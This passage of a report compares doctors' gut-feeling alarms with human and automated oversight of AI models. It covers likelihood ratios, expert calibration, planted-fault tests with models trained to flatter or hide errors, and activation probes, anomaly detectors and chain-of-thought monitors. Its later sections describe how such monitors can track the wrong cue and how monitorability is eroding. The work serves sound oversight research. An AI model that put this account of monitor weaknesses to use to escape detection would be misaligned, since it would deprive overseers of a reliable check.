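The doctors' alarms caught 2 of the 6 real cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Doctors also raised false alarms in 44 of the other 3,363 cases, or 1.3 per cent. An alarm was therefore 25.5 times as likely in a real case as in any other (the likelihood ratio, calculated from unrounded figures). Of the 46 alarms, 2 were right, a predictive value of about 4 per cent.

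The predictive value was low despite the high ratio because serious infection was so rare. Before considering the doctor's gut feeling, the odds of serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Multiplying these odds by the ratio, 25.5, gives about 1 to 22, which matches the 2 and 44 in the table's first row. The alarm raised the probability of serious infection from about 0.2 per cent to about 4 per cent, so the child was still very likely to be fine. When the doctor had no such feeling, the probability fell to about 0.1 per cent.

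The ratio of 25.5 is very uncertain because it depends on only six sick children. Doctors had a gut feeling about two of them. If they had had one about only one child, the ratio would have been about 13, and with three it would have been about 38. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.0. At the same base rate, about 1.4 per cent of alarms would be right at the lower limit and about 13 per cent at the upper. Even the lower limit would make the alarm informative, but a doctor might reasonably respond differently at the two rates.

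Doctors did not always act on their alarms. Of the 3,890 children in the full sample, 21 went into hospital with a serious infection, and doctors had not referred nine of them at the first visit. In four of those nine cases, the doctor had recorded a gut feeling that something was seriously wrong.

Van den Bruel and colleagues also looked for what had prompted gut feelings when the illness did not seem serious. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing, weight loss and convulsions all contributed to them. Among the circumstances surrounding the illness, the strongest factor was the parents' concern that it was unlike anything they had seen before, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36 (confidence interval 12 to 107). The researchers may have strengthened this link by telling doctors that a gut feeling might come from a parent's behaviour, such as unusual anxiety. Together, all the factors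 they recorded accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feelings.

Some of the doctors' accuracy may have come from listening to parents, who know how their child normally behaves. A hospital that hears from a worried mother and an uneasy doctor may therefore be hearing the same evidence twice. *Physicians' appraisal of parental concerns*, which drew on interviews with physicians, identified fatigue as an important influence on how they weigh what parents tell them.

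The more experienced Flemish doctors had gut feelings less often, and theirs were no more accurate. The odds of having a gut feeling separate from the clinical assessment fell by about 5 per cent for each year of experience. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to include the cues behind their gut feelings in their conscious assessment. If so, experienced doctors may raise fewer unexplained alarms because they can explain more of their alarms.

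### Weaker alarms in other settings

Doctors' alarms have been less informative in other studies. Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues had 155 Spanish GPs complete the questionnaire for 1,487 adults who came in with a new complaint in 2019 and 2020. The GPs felt alarm in 22 per cent of consultations. Within two months, 64 of the 1,385 patients with known outcomes had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The GPs had felt alarm with 59 per cent of these patients and roughly 21 per cent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Of the patients who prompted alarm, 12 per cent received such a diagnosis.

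Some of the Spanish GPs' alarms may have reflected difficulty understanding the patient more than the patient's health. The GPs felt alarm in about 30 per cent of consultations held in a language other than their own, compared with 20 per cent of those in their native language. However, the patients they saw in a non-native language may have been sicker in ways the researchers did not measure.

The third study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), covered 162 feverish children in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, Latvia. Of these, 46 had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 23 of those 46 children and with 19 of the other 116. The table compares the three studies.

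| Patients | Base rate | Share of cases with an alarm | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders: children judged not seriously ill | 0.2% | 1.4% | 33% | 1.3% | 25.5 | 4% |
| Spain: adults with a new complaint, after two months | 4.6% | 22% | 59% | 21% | 2.8 | 12% |
| Riga: feverish children in an emergency department | 28% | 26% | 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 55% |

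Ranking these doctors by the share of their alarms that proved right puts the Flemish doctors last, although their alarms had by far the highest likelihood ratio. That share mostly reflects how common serious illness was in each group.

The Flemish ratio may be high partly by luck, since there were only six cases. The doctors also raised alarms sparingly. Overseers who speak up only when a feeling is strong will raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers, so a likelihood ratio depends on the overseer's threshold for speaking up as well as on the overseer. Urbane and colleagues suggest that the results in Flanders and Riga also differed because emergency doctors had usually never met the child before, so they could not tell unusual behaviour from the child's normal manner.

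Urbane and colleagues describe the result of their Riga study confusingly. They call gut feeling "not significantly predictive" of serious bacterial infection, but the likelihood ratio of 3.1 has a confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.1. An interval that excludes 1 means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link, and they also report that gut feelings were significantly more common among the infected children. They probably meant that the alarm was too weak to establish a diagnosis by itself, which is a reasonable judgment about its usefulness, but a reader of the abstract could wrongly conclude that the alarm carried no information.

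The evidence on cancer covers many more patients. Yao, Kaneko and colleagues note in *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice* (2023) that symptoms alone often fail to reveal cancer in general practice, partly because it is so rare there. In *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer in primary care* (2020), Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues combined four studies with more than 17,000 patients. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling as when they had not (confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94).

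This odds ratio compares the odds of cancer after an alarm with the odds after no alarm. For any informative alarm, it is larger than the likelihood ratio, which compares the odds after an alarm with the odds before it. In a Norwegian study included in the review, GPs had a gut feeling about 58 of 82 patients with cancer and 1,457 of 5,287 without it. Those counts give an odds ratio of 6.35 but a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, close to the Spanish figure.

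The results of the four studies varied more than chance would explain. The outlier, with an odds ratio of 1.94, was a Danish study of patients whom GPs had already referred to a special pathway for vague but worrying symptoms. Without it, the combined odds ratio rises to 5.43 and the excess variation disappears. A gut feeling may add less when doctors already suspect serious illness in every patient in the group.

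Studies of more urgent complaints give similar results. *Accuracy of the general practitioner's sense of alarm when confronted with dyspnoea* (2020) found that a GP's alarm about a patient with breathlessness or chest pain roughly doubled the odds that the patient had a life-threatening disease (a likelihood ratio of about 2). Elbi, Yokus and colleagues have planned a follow-up in several European countries.

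*Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) tested emergency doctors' overall impressions, which are broader than gut feelings, of 444 patients in Basel with signs of infection. The doctors had seen the patients and knew the history taken by the triage nurses, but had no blood test or scan results. They rated the likelihood of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10. After adjustment for age and sex, these ratings separated patients with and without bacterial infections better than any of the blood markers tested. The doctors scored 0.87 and the best marker 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

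The same doctors were much worse at estimating the risk of death. They judged that 82 patients had a more than 50 per cent chance of dying within 30 days, but only 16 of those patients, or about 20 per cent, died. Their judgments were still informative, with a likelihood ratio of 3.45. An overseer's alarm can therefore deserve attention even when the overseer greatly overestimates the probability of harm.

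The evidence on whether experience makes doctors' alarms more accurate is mixed. In Riga, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for certified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but the intervals overlap widely. *Determinants of general practitioner's cancer-related gut feelings* (Donker, Wiersma and colleagues, 2016) followed patients in 44 Dutch practices. According to Friedemann Smith and colleagues' review, when GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43 per cent of those patients had cancer, compared with 26 per cent for less experienced GPs. But the Dutch GPs filled in a questionnaire only when they had a gut feeling, so the study gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate. The more experienced GPs may have been more accurate, seen more patients with cancer, or waited for a stronger feeling before reporting one.

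### Reassurance and the absence of alarm

In Riga, doctors' reassurance was more informative than their alarm. Of the 161 children with a recorded answer, doctors felt that 46 had a mild illness that would pass, and only 2 of those 46 had a serious bacterial infection. The likelihood ratio for the absence of infection was 8.8, but its interval runs from 2.2 to 34.8, so the advantage over alarm could be due to chance.

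Reassurance was also different from a lack of alarm. Of the 120 children about whom the doctor had no gut feeling of danger, 23 (19 per cent) had a serious infection, compared with 4 per cent of those about whom the doctor felt reassured. Many doctors evidently felt neither alarm nor reassurance. A low score in the half-second mammogram ratings was weak evidence that nothing was wrong, but those ratings don't settle whether to believe an expert who actively feels that all is well. The Riga results suggest that researchers should record the two feelings separately.

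The Spanish study cannot add to this because its researchers left out the 43 consultations with no clear gut feeling and classed all the others as either alarm or reassurance. Reassurance therefore meant only the absence of alarm, and 2.5 per cent of the reassuring cases still turned out to be serious within two months.

### How extra tests and visible symptoms affect the figures

A doctor's alarm can look more accurate than it is because it prompts tests. When the Spanish GPs felt a sense of alarm, they sent 52 per cent of patients to outpatient specialists within six months, compared with 32 per cent when they felt reassured. They also ordered more blood tests and scans. In the Norwegian cancer study, doctors investigated 89.5 per cent of the patients who had given them a gut feeling and 30.6 per cent of the others.

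Part of the apparent accuracy of the Norwegian GPs' gut feelings may have come from looking harder for cancer in the patients who prompted them. Suppose that the gut feelings were worthless, that 2 per cent of patients had cancer whether or not they prompted one, and that only an investigation could reveal it. Given how often each group was investigated, doctors would have found cancer in about 1.8 per cent of patients who prompted a gut feeling and 0.6 per cent of the others, an odds ratio of about 3. The actual odds ratio was about twice that. The assumption that only an investigation could reveal cancer is also extreme, since many cancers eventually become apparent anyway, and GPs order tests for good reasons.

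Longer follow-up should reduce this bias because missed illnesses have time to emerge. In Spain, the likelihood ratio fell from 2.8 at two months to 2.4 at six months. The drop fits this explanation, although some patients may have developed a new disease in the meantime.

Van den Bruel and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Doctors referred children more often after a gut feeling, and referred children are more likely to receive a hospital diagnosis. They point out that gut feeling was similarly informative among children whom doctors had not initially referred because they did not seem seriously ill. This reduces the concern somewhat, but it depends on the same six cases.

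Many recorded gut feelings were also not really unexplained. In Riga, doctors' alarm proved right for 23 children, and the doctors had noted at least one recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath, in 21 of them. About 60 per cent of the Spanish patients had a symptom associated with cancer, and GPs felt alarm about these patients more often than about the others. A checklist might have identified many of the same patients.

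The Flemish study comes closest to isolating unexplained alarms, because it includes a separate analysis of children whom the doctor had examined and judged not seriously ill. Its result suggests that a gut feeling can add something to a competent assessment. How much it adds is unclear, and the larger studies can't be used to estimate this because they mix unexplained alarms with ordinary clinical suspicion.

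### How GPs use the feeling

Doctors usually treat a gut feeling as a prompt to gather evidence rather than as a conclusion. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, interviewed 19 GPs in Oxfordshire, England, who could refer patients through a pathway that accepts gut feeling as a criterion. The GPs said that a gut feeling led them to ask the patient more questions, order tests and check whether the patient could meet the formal referral criteria.

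They also discussed the feeling with colleagues, which could supply reasons for it or weaken it. One GP said that presenting a case at a practice meeting made her identify the features that were bothering her. Her colleagues might then share her unease, or tell her that their own gut feeling was that nothing was wrong.

GPs also had practical motives for building a case, because they worried that a specialist would dismiss a referral based on a feeling. A GP with 26 years' experience said that senior hospital doctors would accept a patient if she told them she was unhappy managing the case. Another, qualified for two years, had received poor responses and said she would never write "gut feeling" in a referral letter. Hospital doctors may have been responding to seniority, although in Flanders senior GPs' gut feelings were no more accurate. In *GP referral to rapid diagnostic centres for non-specific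 cancer symptoms* (White, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), GPs said that a pathway for vague symptoms had reduced their need to "game the system".

These accounts explain how doctors use gut feelings, but they are weak evidence that the feelings are right. None of the 19 GPs recalled a mistaken gut feeling about cancer that had done harm. But the researchers had also invited GPs who had never cited gut feeling in a referral, and none of those GPs took part. Doctors may also never hear about harm from unnecessary tests.

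The advice from Flanders is similarly limited. Van den Bruel and colleagues argue that a doctor who has a gut feeling that something is wrong should have to examine the child fully, seek advice from someone more experienced and tell the parents what to watch for. They warn that if inexperienced doctors referred every child they had a gut feeling about, emergency departments could get many unnecessary visits.

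### What carries over to AI testing

The medical evidence supports taking an experienced tester's unease seriously even when the formal assessment is good. The Flemish figures show that a run of false alarms about a rare danger does not prove that a tester's feelings are worthless.

The likelihood ratios for doctors' unexplained alarms range from about 2 to 25, depending on the patients, the disease and the threshold for an alarm. Nobody has grounds for assuming that the ratio for a tester's unease about a chatbot falls in that range.

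Familiarity with what is normal may matter in both fields. A tester who has worked with a model's earlier versions is more like a family doctor, while one who is new to the model is more like a doctor in the Riga emergency department. Long-standing users, like the parents, might notice a change that a newcomer would miss. These comparisons are plausible, but no medical study can confirm them for AI.

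AI testers could easily copy this method by recording whether they feel alarm, reassurance, neither or uncertainty before they see the automated results. This takes a minute and prevents them from remembering their unease differently after a release goes wrong. The Riga researchers excluded 24 patients because doctors had not completed the form before seeing test results.

The outcomes are much harder to obtain. Van den Bruel and colleagues had hospital records for thousands of children and a fixed list of diagnoses. AI companies have no comparable list, and without one, almost any later fault could seem to confirm a vague alarm. They also have few cases. At five major updates a year, as with GPT-4o, a company would need 40 years to accumulate 200 releases. Successive versions of a model may share faults, so those releases would provide less information than 200 unrelated patients.

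A company has an advantage over a hospital because it can keep testing a halted version. To avoid the bias from extra tests, it would also have to investigate a random sample of the versions that worried nobody as thoroughly as those that caused alarm. Otherwise, like officers who search only after a drug dog's alert, it would never learn what its testers had missed.

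## Testing human overseers before relying on their alarms

If an AI company has too few past releases to judge its testers by, it can give them problems whose answers it already knows. Risk analysts have tested experts this way since the late 1980s, when Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed what he called the classical model. They have used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The method suits overseers because it scores people's judgments without requiring them to give reasons.

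### How the classical model scores an expert

The analyst starts by asking calibration questions, which the experts can't answer with certainty but whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of asking in November about the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe, when the official report is due in December.

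For each question, the expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest value, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest. The values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

The statistical-accuracy score compares these expected shares, p, with the shares of true answers that actually fell in each range, s. The mismatch between them is

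I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

which is zero when the shares match exactly. If the expert's probabilities are sound and there are M questions, the quantity 2M × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such mismatches get by chance. The score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed (a p-value). A score of 1 is perfect, and a score near zero means that bad luck is a very poor explanation for the expert's errors.

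Suppose an expert is tested on 20 questions, the smallest number that allows a perfect score. If the true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the expert's four ranges, the shares match the expected ones and the score is 1. If they fall 6, 4, 4 and 6, then 12 answers lie outside the expert's outer values instead of the expected 2. The mismatch is 0.6 ln(6) + 0.4 ln(0.44), or about 0.75. Multiplying by 40 gives 30, and the score is the chance of a value that large, about 1.4 in a million. With only 10 questions, the same proportions would give a score of about 0.002, because 10 questions are weaker evidence.

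An expert could score well on accuracy by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore rewards experts for concentrating their probability in a small part of the full range of plausible answers. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of that full range that the expert's four ranges cover, the score for one question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

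and the analyst averages it over all the questions. Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information, and an expert whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst then combines the experts' forecasts as a weighted average.

The table shows an invented example with three experts and 20 questions. To keep the arithmetic short, every answer is a percentage between 0 and 100, and each expert gives the same three values for every question.

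| Expert | Values given | True answers in each range | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 37% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 63% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.0000014 | 1.76 | 0.0000025 | 0 |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and has the highest information score, but is so overconfident that a low accuracy score cancels this advantage. B gets more weight than A because B's ranges are much narrower and almost as accurate.

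Small differences in accuracy mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave nearly identical answers to 10 questions, except that one expert's middle values were exactly right on four of them. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83 because of how the formula treats answers that fall on a boundary. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good.

### Whether the scores predict later performance

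The obvious alternative to performance weights is to give every expert the same weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights scored higher on accuracy multiplied by information in 32 of the 33.

This comparison is too generous to performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison of the same kind because the analysts judged the weights on the same questions, and with the same scoring formula, that they had used to set them. Colson and Cooke addressed the reuse of questions by setting the weights on 80 per cent of each study's questions and scoring the result on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights still beat equal weights in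 26 of the 33 studies, but on average their combined score was only 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when they were scored on the questions used to set them.

The remaining advantage comes from narrower ranges, which are somewhat less accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. But on questions not used to set the weights, performance weights had a mean accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A safety reviewer whose main fear is being confidently wrong may not accept that trade, even though a planner who needs a sharp forecast may.

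The objection about the scoring formula is harder to answer. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues that used a simpler measure, the distance between the forecast's middle value and the truth. Performance weights came closer in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from reusing the questions in 62 studies, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

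Earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50 per cent. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 per cent chance. This example shows that the bias is real, but not how much of Clemen's result it explains.

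Anyone judging an overseer needs to know whether differences between experts last or are just luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts to make artificial panels, 1,000 times for each study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. A real panel's average accuracy would then exceed that of 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20. Some experts were therefore consistently better than others, though most were poor, with only 133 of the 516 having an accuracy score above 0.05.

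Other researchers doubt that weighting is worth the effort. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out that equal weighting needs no calibration questions and typically works well with groups of 5 to 12. They applied the classical model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and found that it could improve them, but that improvement could not be guaranteed in advance. They leave decision-makers to judge whether the gain justifies the time and effort. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) cite Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are themselves uncertain.

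Equal weighting depends on having enough competent people for their errors to cancel. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested both approaches on panels of language models and found that simple averaging did well when every member was strong but became fragile when unreliable members joined. A company with one or two uneasy testers has too few people to average, so it needs to know how reliable each of them is. It can't settle this by looking at their credentials, because in the reef study some individuals forecast better than their group, but nobody could have identified them in advance from their credentials or demographic details.

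### The IDEA protocol and its written reasons

The reef forecasts came from the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the problem and makes a private estimate. The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss them, but they don't have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these, usually with equal weights.

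For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Hemming and colleagues report that experts are less overconfident with this format than when asked for fixed percentiles.

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have used the protocol to estimate risks from AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-hour pilot in which they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The researchers described the model by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The experts' estimates rose from a baseline of 25 per cent without AI to between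 40 and 65 per cent for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, and their opinions differed widely.

The group's later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), applies the protocol to whole attack scenarios. Modeling one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Both projects asked experts to write down the reasons for their estimates, which gives them something to examine in the discussion.

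An overseer who can't explain an alarm has no rationale to write down, and may invent one if the form requires it. A company could accept "no reason I can give" as an answer and keep the rest of the protocol. The private first estimate would be especially useful, because it shows whether two testers became uneasy separately or one influenced the other. A tester who drops an alarm after the discussion may have learned something or may have given in, so the company should keep the answers from before and after the discussion.

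### Testing for alarms with planted faults

Murray, Barrett and colleagues also ran a small test of a human reviewer. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates to check, after falsifying three of them and rewriting the reasons to match. The expert disputed all three, and Murray and colleagues concluded that their review process worked. But their log covers only the falsified estimates. An expert who disputed all 12 would also have caught the three false ones, so the result means little without a count of objections to the other nine. The expert also knew that some values might be false, which would encourage closer checking.

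A company could run a fuller test of this kind on its testers, but it could not use the classical model unchanged, because that model deals with quantities such as percentages and an alarm is a yes-or-no judgment. Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no questions, but according to Hanea and Nane, analysts have rarely used it and it needs many more questions. They also warn that skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. In two studies that compared experts on two types of estimate, those who did better on one tended to do worse on the other. A company that plans to rely on testers' alarms should therefore test those alarms rather than the testers' ability to forecast benchmark scores.

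The adapted test keeps the known answers and replaces the scoring formulas with sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Engineers make copies of a model and train a fault, such as flattering users or hiding mistakes, into some of them. They give the other copies a similar amount of harmless training, because testers may otherwise learn to recognise signs of extra training instead of the fault.

Someone who does not know which copies are faulty then presents them to the tester in random order. After each session, the tester records an alarm or no alarm before seeing any test results or talking to colleagues. The tester does not have to give a reason. An alarm counts as right if the copy is faulty, even if the tester was uneasy about something else. The alarm rate on clean copies shows how often this happens by coincidence.

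In the following example, which is invented, an overseer reviews 40 faulty releases and 40 clean ones.

| | Faulty | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer raised an alarm | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Overseer raised no alarm | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

As in the earlier example of 200 releases, the sensitivity is 60 per cent, the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent and the likelihood ratio is 6. In the test, 24 of the 28 alarms (86 per cent) were right, but only because the engineers made half of the releases faulty. At a base rate of 10 per cent, about 40 per cent of alarms would be right, as before.

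The overseer stayed silent on 40 per cent of faulty releases and 90 per cent of clean ones, so silence multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.44. If a second overseer has the same record and makes independent errors, an alarm from one and silence from the other multiply the odds by 6 × 0.44, or about 2.7. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the probability of danger is then about 23 per cent. A manager who hears only from the overseer who raised the alarm would put it at 40 per cent.

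### How much 80 releases can show

The ratio of 6 is only an estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.3 to 15.7. The interval excludes 1, so the overseer's alarms almost certainly carry some information about the planted faults. But at a base rate of 10 per cent, an alarm would mean a 20 per cent chance of danger at the lower end of the interval and a 64 per cent chance at the upper end. A company might reasonably make different decisions at those two figures.

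Most of this uncertainty comes from the four false alarms. Two would have made the ratio 12, and eight would have made it 3. The company would therefore learn more by adding clean releases than by adding faulty ones. With another 120 clean releases and the same false-alarm rate, the interval would narrow to between 3.5 and 10.2. Adding 120 faulty releases instead would leave the interval almost unchanged. Clean releases are also easier to make, but reviewing them takes a lot of time. At two hours per session, the original 80 releases already take one person four working weeks. Monitor models can review far larger samples.

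The interval also assumes that the 80 results are independent. If the engineers used eight versions of each of five faults, an overseer who recognises one version will probably recognise the other seven, so the true uncertainty is larger. The classical model has the same problem when calibration questions overlap, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction to the model's accuracy score.

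A company that tests ten people and keeps the one with the highest ratio will probably overestimate that person, because the top score usually includes some good luck. The same effect reduced the advantage of performance weights when Colson and Cooke scored them on new questions. The company should likewise test the chosen overseer again with different faults before relying on the ratio.

Scoring testers also gives them a reason to report what will score well instead of what they feel, so the company has to reward honest reports.

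### When planted faults differ from real ones

The test measures how well an overseer detects faults that engineers thought of and knew how to create, but an unexplained alarm is most valuable for faults that nobody has thought of. Results can also differ between kinds of planted fault. Suppose that 20 of the 40 were faults in the model's tone and 20 were attempts to conceal its own errors, and that the overseer caught all 20 tone faults but only 4 of the concealment attempts. The totals would be the same as in the table, but the likelihood ratio would be 10 for tone and 2 for concealment. If the company mainly fears concealment, the overall ratio of 6 would give it far too much confidence in the overseer. It should therefore calculate a separate ratio for each kind of fault, even though each will be less certain because it is based on fewer faults.

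Hanea and Nane prefer to calibrate experts with questions about future events in exactly the field of interest, and accept questions about past events in a neighbouring field only as a last resort. When risk analysts needed to know how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently reached, they had no data for calibration, so they asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. An AI company could likewise test overseers on a familiar fault planted in its new model and on real faults in older models. Doing well on both tests would be some reason to expect an overseer to do well on a new fault in a new model, but not proof.

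Real faults from past releases make especially good test material because nobody designed them to be found. Less famous failures, including versions that a company rejected before launch, would work better than the HH version of GPT-4o, which most experienced testers have read about and might recognise. A company has to save its faulty versions and record what was wrong with them, preferably from the day it discovers each fault.

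Engineers planted no faults in the clean releases, but these are copies of a model that may already have a fault nobody has noticed. The company should investigate the four clean releases that the overseer flagged before counting those alarms as errors. If one of them turned out to be faulty, the overseer would have caught 25 of 41 faulty releases and flagged 3 of 39 clean ones, and the ratio of those rates would rise to about 8.

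Overseers may also behave differently in a test. If they know or guess that half the releases are faulty, they may raise an alarm over unease they would ignore in ordinary work. This would increase both their sensitivity and their false-alarm rate. The company could avoid this problem by occasionally planting a fault among its normal releases, but it would need years to collect 80 results, and the overseer's skill or the models could change in the meantime.

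People usually settle such doubts by comparing predictions with what happens later, but this is not yet possible for the most serious dangers. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not occurred and that near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a model is valid without checking it against outcomes, but the purpose of these models is to avoid those outcomes. As a partial answer, Jackson and colleagues suggest running experiments on the parts of a risk model that allow it. A planted-fault test does this for the overseer, but it does not measure the base rate of real dangers, which the company must estimate some other way.

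A company can check an overseer's test results without waiting for a disaster by counting how often the overseer raises alarms in ordinary work. If the overseer's error rates are the same as in the test and 10 per cent of releases are dangerous, the overseer should raise alarms on roughly 15 per cent of all releases: 6 per cent that are dangerous and 9 per cent that are safe. If the overseer instead raises alarms on half of them, either real releases are dangerous much more often than the company assumed or the overseer has a lower threshold than in the test. The company cannot tell which from the alarm rate alone, and it should not apply the ratio of 6 until it finds out.

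## Testing monitor models before relying on their alarms

Engineers can usually measure a monitor model's error rates more precisely than a human overseer's. But whether those rates hold in use depends on where engineers set the alarm threshold, how often the monitor runs, and how closely the test cases resemble real ones.

### How probes and anomaly detectors produce a score

A language model turns each token of text into lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer and often thousands of numbers long. To build an activation probe, engineers record the activations for texts they have already labelled dangerous or safe, and fit a weight to each position in the list. A simple linear probe then scores a new text of n tokens as

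score = b + (1/n) Σ (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d)

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations for one token, w₁ to w_d are the weights, b is a constant, and the sum runs over all the tokens. A standard function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. A high score means the activations resemble those of the dangerous examples, but it does not show how, because the resemblance is spread over thousands of weights with no individual meaning.

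An anomaly detector needs no dangerous examples. Engineers record activations from trusted cases and calculate their average, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how the activations normally vary together. A common score for a new case x is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For a single activation, a case's distance from the trusted cases is the number of standard deviations from their average. If trusted cases average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 scores 3. With thousands of activations, a departure counts for more if trusted cases vary little in that direction. A detector that uses this distance could in principle respond to a fault nobody has thought of, but a large distance means only that a case is unusual, and many unusual cases are harmless.

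Both kinds of score can track the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, began with test data designed to make a model answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and use a faulty rule when it named Bob. A detector could do well on this data by responding to the name alone. When they replaced each name with a set of 16 and tested the detector on new names, its performance declined or failed to improve on every task but one.

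### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Some monitors are language models that read what another model writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If such a monitor finds a plan to delete a log, it can quote the plan, and a person can check the quotation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring this reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' design decisions could undermine it. It also depends on the written reasoning reflecting what drove the model's actions, which it often does not.

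Evidence grew during 2026 that this opportunity is shrinking. In March, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless someone intervened. By November, OpenAI had concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scaled. It found that base models that predict text better can also solve more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

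The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

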